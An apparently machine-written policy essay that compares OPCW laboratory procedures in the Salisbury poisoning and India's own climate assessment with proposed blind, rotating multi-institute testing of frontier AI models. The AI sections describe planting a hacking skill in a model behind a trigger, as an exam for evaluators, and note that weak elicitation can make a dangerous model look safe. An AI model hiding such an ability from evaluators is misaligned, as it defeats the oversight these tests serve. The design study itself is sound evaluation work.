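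An OPCW team worked in Salisbury from 21 to 23 March. It collected samples from places that might still be contaminated, checked the three patients' identities against photo documents and took their blood. According to OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), it also obtained portions of samples British authorities had taken earlier, to check the British analysis.

The team sealed its samples and took them to the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands. Staff there split each one in front of a British expert and gave Britain a portion. They sent the environmental samples to two designated laboratories and the biomedical samples to two others, according to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018). The treaty requires at least two laboratories whenever inspectors send samples away for analysis. The OPCW's director-general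 chooses the laboratories and doesn't tell member states which ones.

In a real case, a laboratory receives three unlabelled containers holding the sample, a control and a blank. If the laboratory misses the chemical in the control, its method isn't working, and if it finds a nerve agent in the blank, something has contaminated the samples or the equipment. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, from the American laboratory Lawrence Livermore, notes that the official exams at the time were less realistic because the labels showed which container was the blank.

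The OPCW reported on 12 April, 20 days after the samples reached its laboratory. The designated laboratories had found the same toxic chemical that Britain had identified, and it was very pure. The public summary didn't name the chemical, but the full classified report gave members its name and structure. The laboratories' task didn't include finding out who had made or used the chemical, and the summary didn't cover that either.

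That summer the same chemical poisoned two more people in nearby Amesbury, one of whom died. Designated laboratories found it in a small bottle at a concentration of 97–98%, according to the OPCW (2018).

### What Russia accepted and rejected

Russia accepted very little outright. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, Shulgin (2018), its ambassador, relied on the OPCW's report where it suited him, pointing out that it did not mention the word "Novichok" or confirm that the chemical came from Russia. He was right that the laboratories had not traced the chemical's origin. But he also said Russia would accept no conclusions until its experts had access to the victims, the laboratory data and all the information Britain had.

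Russia had already proposed a joint inquiry with Britain. On 4 April, only six of the 41 members of the OPCW's executive council voted for it and 15 voted against, according to the British government's *Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson responds to defeat of Russia's proposals at OPCW*. Shulgin also argued that the treaty contains no procedure for confirming one member's findings. This objection was weak because the treaty lets any member ask for technical help, including the evaluation of a chemical.

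His complaint about data had more merit. According to *OPCW Executive Council meeting*, Britain said that the OPCW had sent the full, unredacted report to every member. But that report contained only the organisation's account of the results. Members did not receive the laboratories' own reports, which could have revealed who had done the work, so Russia could not repeat the analysis. Members of the nuclear test ban's data centre have a stronger right to data, since they can get the raw recordings.

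Two days after the OPCW's report, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed to quote a confidential report by Spiez, a Swiss laboratory. According to McLeish's *The Skripal case*, Lavrov said the samples contained BZ, an incapacitating agent once held by NATO armies, and a chemical used to make it. The director-general explained on 18 April that this second chemical, known as 3Q, came from the control sample. The OPCW's own laboratory had put it there, and both laboratories testing the samples had found it, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). They had identified no other chemical.

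Lavrov had mentioned the 3Q before the OPCW did, so somebody had probably leaked part of the results. A successful control then looked like evidence of a cover-up to anyone who didn't know it was a control. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* also reports that on 13 April, the day before Lavrov's speech, Dutch intelligence stopped Russian officers who were preparing to hack the OPCW's networks. The OPCW later said it had found no sign that they had obtained anything.

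Secrecy about the laboratories made doubts harder to answer. If the OPCW drew two of today's 25 active environmental laboratories at random, leaving out the British and Russian ones, both would be Western about a third of the time. A sceptical government would have no way to find out whether they were.

### Did the method persuade anyone else?

Britain's closest partners don't provide much evidence, because most of the more than two dozen countries that expelled Russian diplomats did so before the laboratories reported. The UN General Assembly's vote that December is only slightly more useful. Its yearly resolution on the chemical weapons treaty, which it normally adopts by consensus, passed by 152 votes to 7 with 22 abstentions. But the resolution covered the whole treaty, and the war in Syria divided members at least as much as Salisbury did.

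The best evidence comes from the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. In January 2019 the executive council agreed to add two families of chemicals, including the agent used in Salisbury. A Canadian diplomat said Russia "dissociated itself from consensus but did not break", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Chemical arms group agrees to ban Salisbury attack poison* (2019). In November the full membership adopted both that proposal and one from Russia by consensus.

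At the same meeting, members voted 106 to 19, with 17 abstentions, to pass a budget that included money for a team to identify who had used chemical weapons. Indonesia voted for it, Kenya and India abstained, and Russia and China voted against, according to McLeish in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. Some members objected to the budget bundling several decisions together, so the vote was not only about blame. Still, governments could agree on which chemicals to control even though they disagreed about whether the OPCW should name culprits.

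The method seems to have persuaded many third states about which chemical was used, but far fewer about who was responsible. Even the first claim needs some caution, because the 2019 decision was partly a bargain that gave Russia additions of its own, and a government can ban a nerve agent without believing Britain's account of its use. But the laboratories had at least given members a shared technical finding to work from.

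### A draw for AI models

The same few institutes have led the joint AI tests so far. An AI version of the OPCW's system would let any qualified institute take a turn leading them.

Institutes would qualify by testing open models, so they wouldn't need a developer's permission. One institute could train a model to show a particular hacking skill only when a request takes a certain form. Others would have to find the skill within 15 working days, and a separate institute would grade them. They would lose marks for missing the skill and fail if they reported one they couldn't demonstrate.

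Suppose eight institutes have qualified and developers submit 12 frontier models a year. A small secretariat could handle each model as follows:

1. It leaves out any institute from the developer's country and draws two of the others in front of observers. If all eight are eligible each time, each institute gets about three models a year.
2. It gives both institutes the same 40 tasks and three connections labelled X, Y and Z. One leads to the new model. Another leads to a control model that completes about 24 of the tasks, as earlier testers have established. The third leads to a weak model that can do almost none of them.
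3. The institutes work separately and report on the same day. Only then does the secretariat reveal which model was which.
4. If an institute's score for the control falls outside the range of 18 to 30, its results don't count and the secretariat draws a replacement. A competent institute would land outside that range by bad luck about 3% of the time.
5. If the two scores for the new model differ by more than nine tasks, the institutes exchange software and logs and run the test again. A third institute checks the scoring. The highest score that survives this check becomes the finding, and the secretariat publishes all the others with it.

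Suppose the draw picks Britain and Kenya. Out of 40 tasks, Britain scores the control model at 25 and the new model at 30. Kenya scores the control at 22 and the new model at only 14. Both control scores are acceptable, but the 16-task gap on the new model is far too large to be chance. When the institutes exchange logs, they find that Kenya's software stopped every attempt after two hours. That was long enough for the control model, but the new model often kept working for five. With the limit removed, Kenya gets 27. The third institute finds two scoring mistakes in Britain's 30, so the published result is 28.

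The rule favours the higher score because a low one may only reflect poor elicitation. The OPCW can't tolerate false positives as readily. An AI institute can support its claim with a log of the model doing the task, which another institute can read.

The secretariat should also publish the names of the two institutes and the results for the controls, which the OPCW doesn't do. Publishing the names would expose the institutes to some political pressure, but it would also let governments see that the testers weren't both close allies of the accuser. Releasing the control results together with the key would make a selective leak like the one about 3Q much less damaging.

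### What doesn't carry over

The OPCW can divide a sample, give the interested country a portion, and keep some in case of a dispute. A copy of an AI model is better than a split sample, since it is identical to the original and doesn't decay. But evaluators would normally have to use the model on the developer's servers, and the developer could alter it between one institute's test and the next. So the developer would have to freeze the tested version, publish a digital fingerprint of its weights, and keep that version available for perhaps two years.

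Controls are weaker in AI too. A chemist knows exactly what went into a control, but someone who trains a skill into a model can't be sure what else the model can do. There is no true blank either, only a model that nobody has managed to get much out of. The control will also usually be older and weaker than the model under test. As the Kenyan result shows, an institute's good score on the control doesn't prove it can draw out everything a stronger model can do.

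A secretariat can remove the new model's name from its answers, but an experienced evaluator will probably soon recognise the model by its speed, style or success. The hidden control would still reveal a broken test, but it would do less to stop an institute that had already decided what it wanted to find.

Access was also easier in the Salisbury case, because the evidence was on British soil and Britain invited the team in. With a closed AI model, the accused developer would hold the evidence.

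### Does rotation waste expertise?

If a draw sends a model to two newer institutes, they may miss an ability that Britain's more practised team would have found. The choice of tester matters more for AI than for chemistry because an AI model's score depends on the tester's skill. When two laboratories can both identify a nerve agent, it makes little difference which of them does the work.

Proficiency tests partly address this objection. The OPCW rotates work only among laboratories with good recent grades on these tests, and an AI network could do the same. But the tests set a minimum standard, so the eighth-best institute could pass and still be weaker than the best one.

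A restricted draw would help with the rest. If three of the eight institutes have long experience, the secretariat could draw one tester from those three and the other from the remaining five. Each experienced institute would then test four models a year, and each newer one two or three. Every model would get at least one expert team, and the newer institutes would learn from comparing results. The drawback is that one of the three experienced institutes would have a part in every finding, so a government that distrusted all three would be less reassured.

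Exams would also have to keep up with the models. The OPCW offers two environmental tests a year, and the chemistry changes slowly. But an AI institute that passed an exam in January by evaluating a model that can work for an hour might be unprepared by June to evaluate one that can work for a day. The preparers would need new control models every few months, and someone would have to pay the staff who make them.

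The network would have to suspend institutes that fell behind, including those of rich and influential members. The OPCW has apparently suspended a Japanese military laboratory under rules its members had agreed long before. AI institutes should agree on their own pass marks before the first exam, because agreement will be much harder once a government knows that its institute has failed.

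## India's own climate assessment and the question of acceptance

Plans to share or rotate AI testing assume that a government will believe a finding more readily if its own experts helped to make it. India's dispute with the UN's climate panel offers mixed evidence for this. Indian scientists had helped the panel produce the claim that their government's experts challenged in 2009, while an assessment a year later by a network India had built itself mostly supported the panel.

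### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for the world's governments. In its 2007 report, the panel said that Himalayan glaciers were shrinking faster than any others and, at the present rate, were very likely to disappear by 2035 or sooner. This was alarming for northern India, where farms, industry and households depend on the meltwater.

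The date was also wrong. *The predictive state* (Mahony, 2014) traces it to a glaciologist's remark in a magazine interview in the late 1990s, which reached the IPCC through publications that had not been peer reviewed. The journalist who later reported the problem in *Science* told Mahony that Indian glaciologists had been murmuring about it, but that none would say so on the record because the IPCC was so eminent.

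The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, asked V. K. Raina, a retired deputy head of the Geological Survey of India, to review the Indian evidence. The ministry released his discussion paper, *Himalayan Glaciers*, in November 2009. Raina (2009) found that the glaciers were shrinking, but not at the abnormal rates reported in Alaska and Greenland. The front of the Gangotri glacier, which feeds the Ganges, retreated about 20 metres a year until 2000 and had almost stopped by 2009. Raina called it premature to say that global warming was making the glaciers retreat abnormally.

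That conclusion went further than the data justified. Raina compared ice loss between regions using six of India's roughly 10,000 glaciers, each with ten years of records. All the observed glaciers had lost ice overall in the last three decades of the twentieth century. Raina also wanted many centuries of observations before anyone linked the movement of a glacier's front to changes in climate. A government that adopted this standard could put off accepting the link for a very long time.

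The paper carried a disclaimer that its views were not necessarily the ministry's, but The Hindu still reported that "India" had challenged the internationally accepted view. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". According to The Independent, he also called it "unsubstantiated" and Ramesh's support for it "arrogant". Pachauri was right that the paper had weaknesses, but his own panel's report contained the worse mistake. Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on* reports that even prominent people convinced of climate change called for Pachauri's resignation.

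On 9 December, members of the Indian parliament asked the government whether the glaciers would disappear by 2035. In the reply, recorded in the Lok Sabha's *Melting of Himalayan Glaciers* (2009), Ramesh repeated the IPCC's claim without saying that it was wrong. He then cast doubt on the much better supported idea that warming was shrinking the glaciers, saying that the retreat was part of a natural cycle and that global warming was one of several possible causes.

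The panel corrected itself on 20 January 2010, saying that one paragraph of a 938-page volume relied on poorly substantiated estimates and that the panel's standards of evidence had not been properly applied to it (IPCC, 2010). The panel stood by its broader conclusion that glaciers and snow cover would shrink faster during the century and leave less water for regions that depend on them.

Indians had been involved throughout. The glaciologist in the magazine interview, Syed Hasnain, was Indian, as were Pachauri and Murari Lal, one of the four scientists who led the chapter containing the error. Their involvement didn't prevent the mistake or protect the chapter from criticism at home. This is only weak evidence against involving national experts, because the critics were right about the date. Still, having a few nationals in important roles evidently doesn't make a report feel like a country's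 own, since many of the people Mahony interviewed in Delhi saw the IPCC as a Western institution even though an Indian chaired it.

### What India's network found

Ramesh launched the Indian Network for Climate Change Assessment (INCCA) on 14 October 2009, more than three weeks before the ministry released Raina's paper, so the public row can't be why India created the network. It brought together more than 220 scientists from over 120 institutions, many of whom had already worked on India's first national report under the UN climate convention.

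Ramesh explained the reasons in the foreword to the Ministry of Environment and Forests' *Climate Change and India* (2009). In the early 1990s, American experts had estimated that India's rice fields gave off about 38 million tonnes of methane a year. Indian scientists led by A. P. Mitra then took careful measurements in the fields, and the accepted figure fell to between 2 and 6 million tonnes. This is Ramesh's account, and the lower figure suited India, which was resisting pressure to cut its emissions. But anyone who doubted the result could in principle check it by taking their own measurements.

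The network's main climate assessment, INCCA's *Climate Change and India* (2010), appeared in November 2010. It covered farming, water, health and natural ecosystems in four regions, and looked ahead to the 2030s because Ramesh wanted projections for a period when the scientists would still be alive to answer for them. Some of its findings depended heavily on foreign work:

| Subject | Finding for the 2030s | Main inputs |
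|---|---|---|
| Temperature across India | 1.7–2.0°C warmer than in 1961–1990 | A British regional climate model and an IPCC emissions scenario |
| Sea level | Continued rise, using global figures as a first approximation | IPCC projections |
| Himalayan forests | Vegetation changes in 56% of the areas modelled | Projections from the British model, plus climate records from a British research unit |
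| Maize in the north-east | Yields about 40% lower | Indian weather records, Indian and international soil data, and the British model |
| Apples in Himachal Pradesh | Lower production, moving to higher ground | Local trends in harvests and temperatures |

The scientists even used global data on India's terrain, soil and land use to model river flows, because they couldn't get Indian data. To its credit, INCCA discloses this, so a reader can tell that the apple finding is much better independent evidence than the temperature figure.

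The assessment moved India closer to the IPCC's main conclusions, or at least kept it from moving away. It starts from the panel's finding that humans are changing the climate. It also suggests that the panel's sea-level projections may be too low, since satellites showed the sea rising by 3.4 millimetres a year, about 80% faster than the average IPCC model projection of 1.9. A later Indian assessment gave further cause for concern, projecting that the Indian Himalayas could warm by 2.6–4.6°C by 2100 even if the government kept its promises on emissions, according to Eos' *A Future of Retreating Glaciers in the Himalayas*.

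Ramesh took a different tone in his foreword, writing that India should not depend on foreign studies of its glaciers, monsoons or sea levels, and that the scientific consensus on many of these was debatable. Yet in a speech the same month he said rising sea levels were the one subject on which there was no controversy. A government can evidently use the same assessment both to endorse international science and to distance itself from it.

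### Did the network change anyone's mind?

In February 2010, weeks after the IPCC admitted its mistake, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh said that India had "full confidence in the IPCC process and its leadership". Padma (2010) reports that Singh also promised to send INCCA's findings to the panel for its next report. Until then, Indian scientists had contributed to the IPCC only as individuals, so this would be their first institutional involvement.

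INCCA had not yet published any findings when Singh spoke, so it is hard to credit India's own assessment with making the country more willing to trust the panel. India's position on climate policy had already begun to shift in 2007, when Singh promised that its emissions per person would never exceed those of industrialised countries. Some commentators attribute the shift to a fear of diplomatic isolation. Singh may also have been standing by Pachauri, a fellow Indian under attack.

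A better clue comes from a debate over whether international bodies should monitor India's efforts to cut emissions. In this case, at least, Ramesh used India's ability to disagree with foreign experts as an argument for cooperating with them. Members of parliament had accused him of giving away sovereignty. According to Mahony, he replied partly by pointing to cases in which Indian scientists had overturned accepted views, and argued that a country able to do that need not be defensive about outside monitoring.

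Mahony's evidence comes from 27 interviews in Delhi in early 2012, along with newspapers and official documents. These sources show well how scientists, journalists and politicians understood the dispute. They can't show what India would have believed without its network, and the interviewees may have remembered their earlier views as more consistent than they were.

### Research on participation and trust

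Concern about foreign expertise in India was much older than the glacier dispute. Kandlikar and Sagar (1997), in *Climate Change Science and Policy*, examined how India funded and organised its climate research. They distinguished between the capacity to react to new findings, by working out what they mean for one's own country, and the capacity to shape international discussion. India had a little of each, but far less than rich countries. They argued that a research community dominated by rich countries was unlikely to persuade scientists and officials elsewhere that it had covered their concerns.

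*Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?*, by the political scientist Frank Biermann, found that bodies like the IPCC had some influence on policy in India, but not much. Biermann's reasons included the low priority of global environmental problems in Indian politics, weak independent research capacity, and the small number of experts from developing countries who took part. According to Mahony, a 2001 version of the study also reported that the Indian government did little to advertise places on the panel, pay for travel or organise reviews of its drafts.

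The study covers one country and several causes at once, so it can't isolate the effect of participation. A government that cares little about an issue will probably send few experts and also ignore the report, and inviting more of its experts wouldn't by itself fix that.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen's research on Brazil, based on interviews with scientists and officials, more directly challenges the idea that participation creates trust. *Trust Through Participation?* (2007) describes Brazilian officials who remained suspicious of international climate science even when Brazilians had helped produce it. Some thought that scientists who trained abroad or worked on foreign-led projects had absorbed foreign priorities. An AI institute could easily meet the same suspicion. Some Kenyan officials may see a Kenyan evaluator who trained in London and works under a British grant as Britain's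 representative, even if British officials consider that person a local expert.

David Cash and colleagues gave an influential explanation of why governments use some assessments and ignore others. They compared cases in which scientists advised policymakers on the environment, and found that influence depended on whether the people receiving the advice judged that the evidence was sound (credibility), that it addressed a decision they had to make (relevance, which they called salience), and that the process had treated their interests and views fairly (legitimacy). *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) similarly examines how an assessment's design affects its influence.

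The 2035 claim was highly relevant to India because a government planning its water supply needs dates. It lacked credibility once anyone checked the sources, and the IPCC's reputation as a Western body weakened the claim's legitimacy. INCCA could help most with relevance and legitimacy. But its work could be less credible abroad, because most of its contributors worked for government research institutes and foreigners might suspect them of serving national interests. Cash and colleagues also noticed this kind of trade-off.

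The scheme is useful for spotting what an assessment lacks, but it is hard to test. Officials whose government accepted a report will probably say the process was fair. That could be because its legitimacy led to acceptance, or because acceptance changed how they remember the process. *Participant Diversity* applies a similar idea to the IPCC, tracing the panel's authority to both its expertise and its claim to speak for many voices. It also notes that people from poorer countries face barriers to contributing even after they are given a place.

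### What national authors do to a report

Participation may also change what a report says. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, examined government comments on a draft summary of the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions. IPCC authors were more likely to accept comments from the government of the country where they worked. This held for additions and deletions, and the changes affected substance as well as wording.

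Crippa and Bayer doubt that governments put direct pressure on authors, because authors who were government officials didn't seem to favour their own governments. They think academics favour their governments to help their careers, since governments award research money and prestigious appointments. Another, more innocent possibility is that authors and officials from the same country read the same studies and notice the same omissions.

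Crippa and Bayer also surveyed 225 IPCC authors, using an experiment in which each author judged government comments whose country of origin varied at random. Authors didn't favour comments from their own country. Crippa and Bayer suggest that favouritism appears only when authors decide as a team and can justify a choice by pointing to the full report, neither of which was possible in the survey. That may be right, but they offered it to explain a result that didn't match their main finding, so it needs to be tested separately.

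This bias matters for acceptance. A government might trust a report more only because its own nationals had made it more agreeable, and other governments would then have reason to trust it less. The bias also favours countries with many authors, most of which don't feel excluded.

The experiment measures how nationality affects authors, but the question for AI is how the authors' nationality affects readers. A more direct experiment would give officials in several countries the same warning about an AI model and randomly vary who had tested it: Americans alone, Americans with the officials' own national institute, or the national institute alone. Half the warnings should be false, because a method that makes officials believe every warning, true or false, is no improvement. The published joint AI tests measured how models behaved but did not record whether the participating governments found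 the results more believable.

### Correcting, convincing and rejecting

A national body can correct errors in other people's findings, make true findings easier to believe, or give its government grounds to reject findings it dislikes. These three roles can look the same from outside, because in each case a government announces that its own scientists have reached a view.

The methane measurements replaced a poor figure with a better one, which scientists elsewhere came to accept. Corrections like this are valuable to everyone, including people who never doubted the original figure. But they don't show that national involvement makes governments more trusting, because the government ended up believing a different figure from the one it was first given.

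INCCA's warming projections and Singh's endorsement of the IPCC are the most likely to have made a true finding easier to believe. The evidence for this effect is the weakest, because India might have accepted the same conclusions anyway. The parliamentary answer of December 2009 looks more like a rejection, or at least an excuse to wait. Ramesh used the Geological Survey's work to describe the glaciers' retreat as natural and called for long-term studies of its causes.

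Raina's paper helped to discredit a false date, but it also spread unjustified doubt about the role of warming. Anyone judging a national institute should therefore look at individual findings and ask whether outsiders could check them. It also helps to know whether the institute has ever published findings unwelcome to its government.

### When agreement means something

Agreement between two evaluators is persuasive only if they could have disagreed. Suppose 100 of 200 AI models have a dangerous ability. An American test for that ability flags 90 of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 20 of the harmless ones. An Indian institute tests the same models with equal accuracy.

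If the two tests make their mistakes independently, both will flag 81 of the dangerous models and only four of the harmless ones. But suppose that both institutes use the same faulty scoring program, and that it causes all their mistakes. They will then flag exactly the same models:

| Evidence | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
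| American test alone | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| Both tests, independent mistakes | 81 | 4 | 95% |
| Both tests, shared mistakes | 90 | 20 | 82% |

If a shared flaw causes the same mistakes in both tests, the Indian test adds nothing to the American one, however honest and skilled the Indian staff are. It adds little even if the tests share only some of their mistakes. For example, if the program causes 15 of the 20 false alarms and the remaining mistakes are independent, the chance that a model flagged by both tests is dangerous rises only to 84%.

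The same arithmetic applies to an institute that would never contradict its ally. If it endorses every American warning, its endorsement leaves the chance at 82%. A government that wants other countries to value its institute's agreement should therefore let the institute disagree publicly. India's support for the IPCC in February 2010 carried a little more weight because its ministry had just shown it was willing to challenge the panel.

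INCCA's temperature projection used a British model and one of the IPCC's own scenarios, so it could have repeated errors in either. The methane measurements could easily have confirmed the American estimate, but they didn't. AI institutes that use the same tasks, scaffolding and automatic scorer could repeat shared errors in much the same way as INCCA's temperature projection, and having nine institutes sign a report on a test run by a tenth does not add another test.

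Common methods still make scores easier to compare, so a reasonable compromise would be for each institute to run the common test and then add a smaller one of its own, with its own tasks and scoring. It should finish its own test before seeing anyone else's results, so that it isn't tempted to adjust the settings until the numbers match.

### When a weak test becomes an excuse

Disagreement also needs careful interpretation, particularly when an institute finds nothing. Suppose a newer institute retests the 110 models that the Americans flagged. It never raises a false alarm, but it can draw out the dangerous ability only half the time. It will confirm 45 of the 90 dangerous models and clear the other 45 along with all 20 harmless ones, so a model it clears still has a 69% chance of being dangerous.

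A minister who wanted to buy that model could truthfully say that the country's own experts had tested it and found no danger. This could happen without anyone pressuring the evaluators, since poor elicitation is enough to make a model look safe.

The institute could guard against this by reporting how likely its test was to find the ability if it was there. It could estimate this roughly through exams in which it looks for abilities planted in a model, like the exams an AI version of the chemical weapons laboratories would use. If the institute missed half of the planted abilities, the minister would have to include that in the statement.
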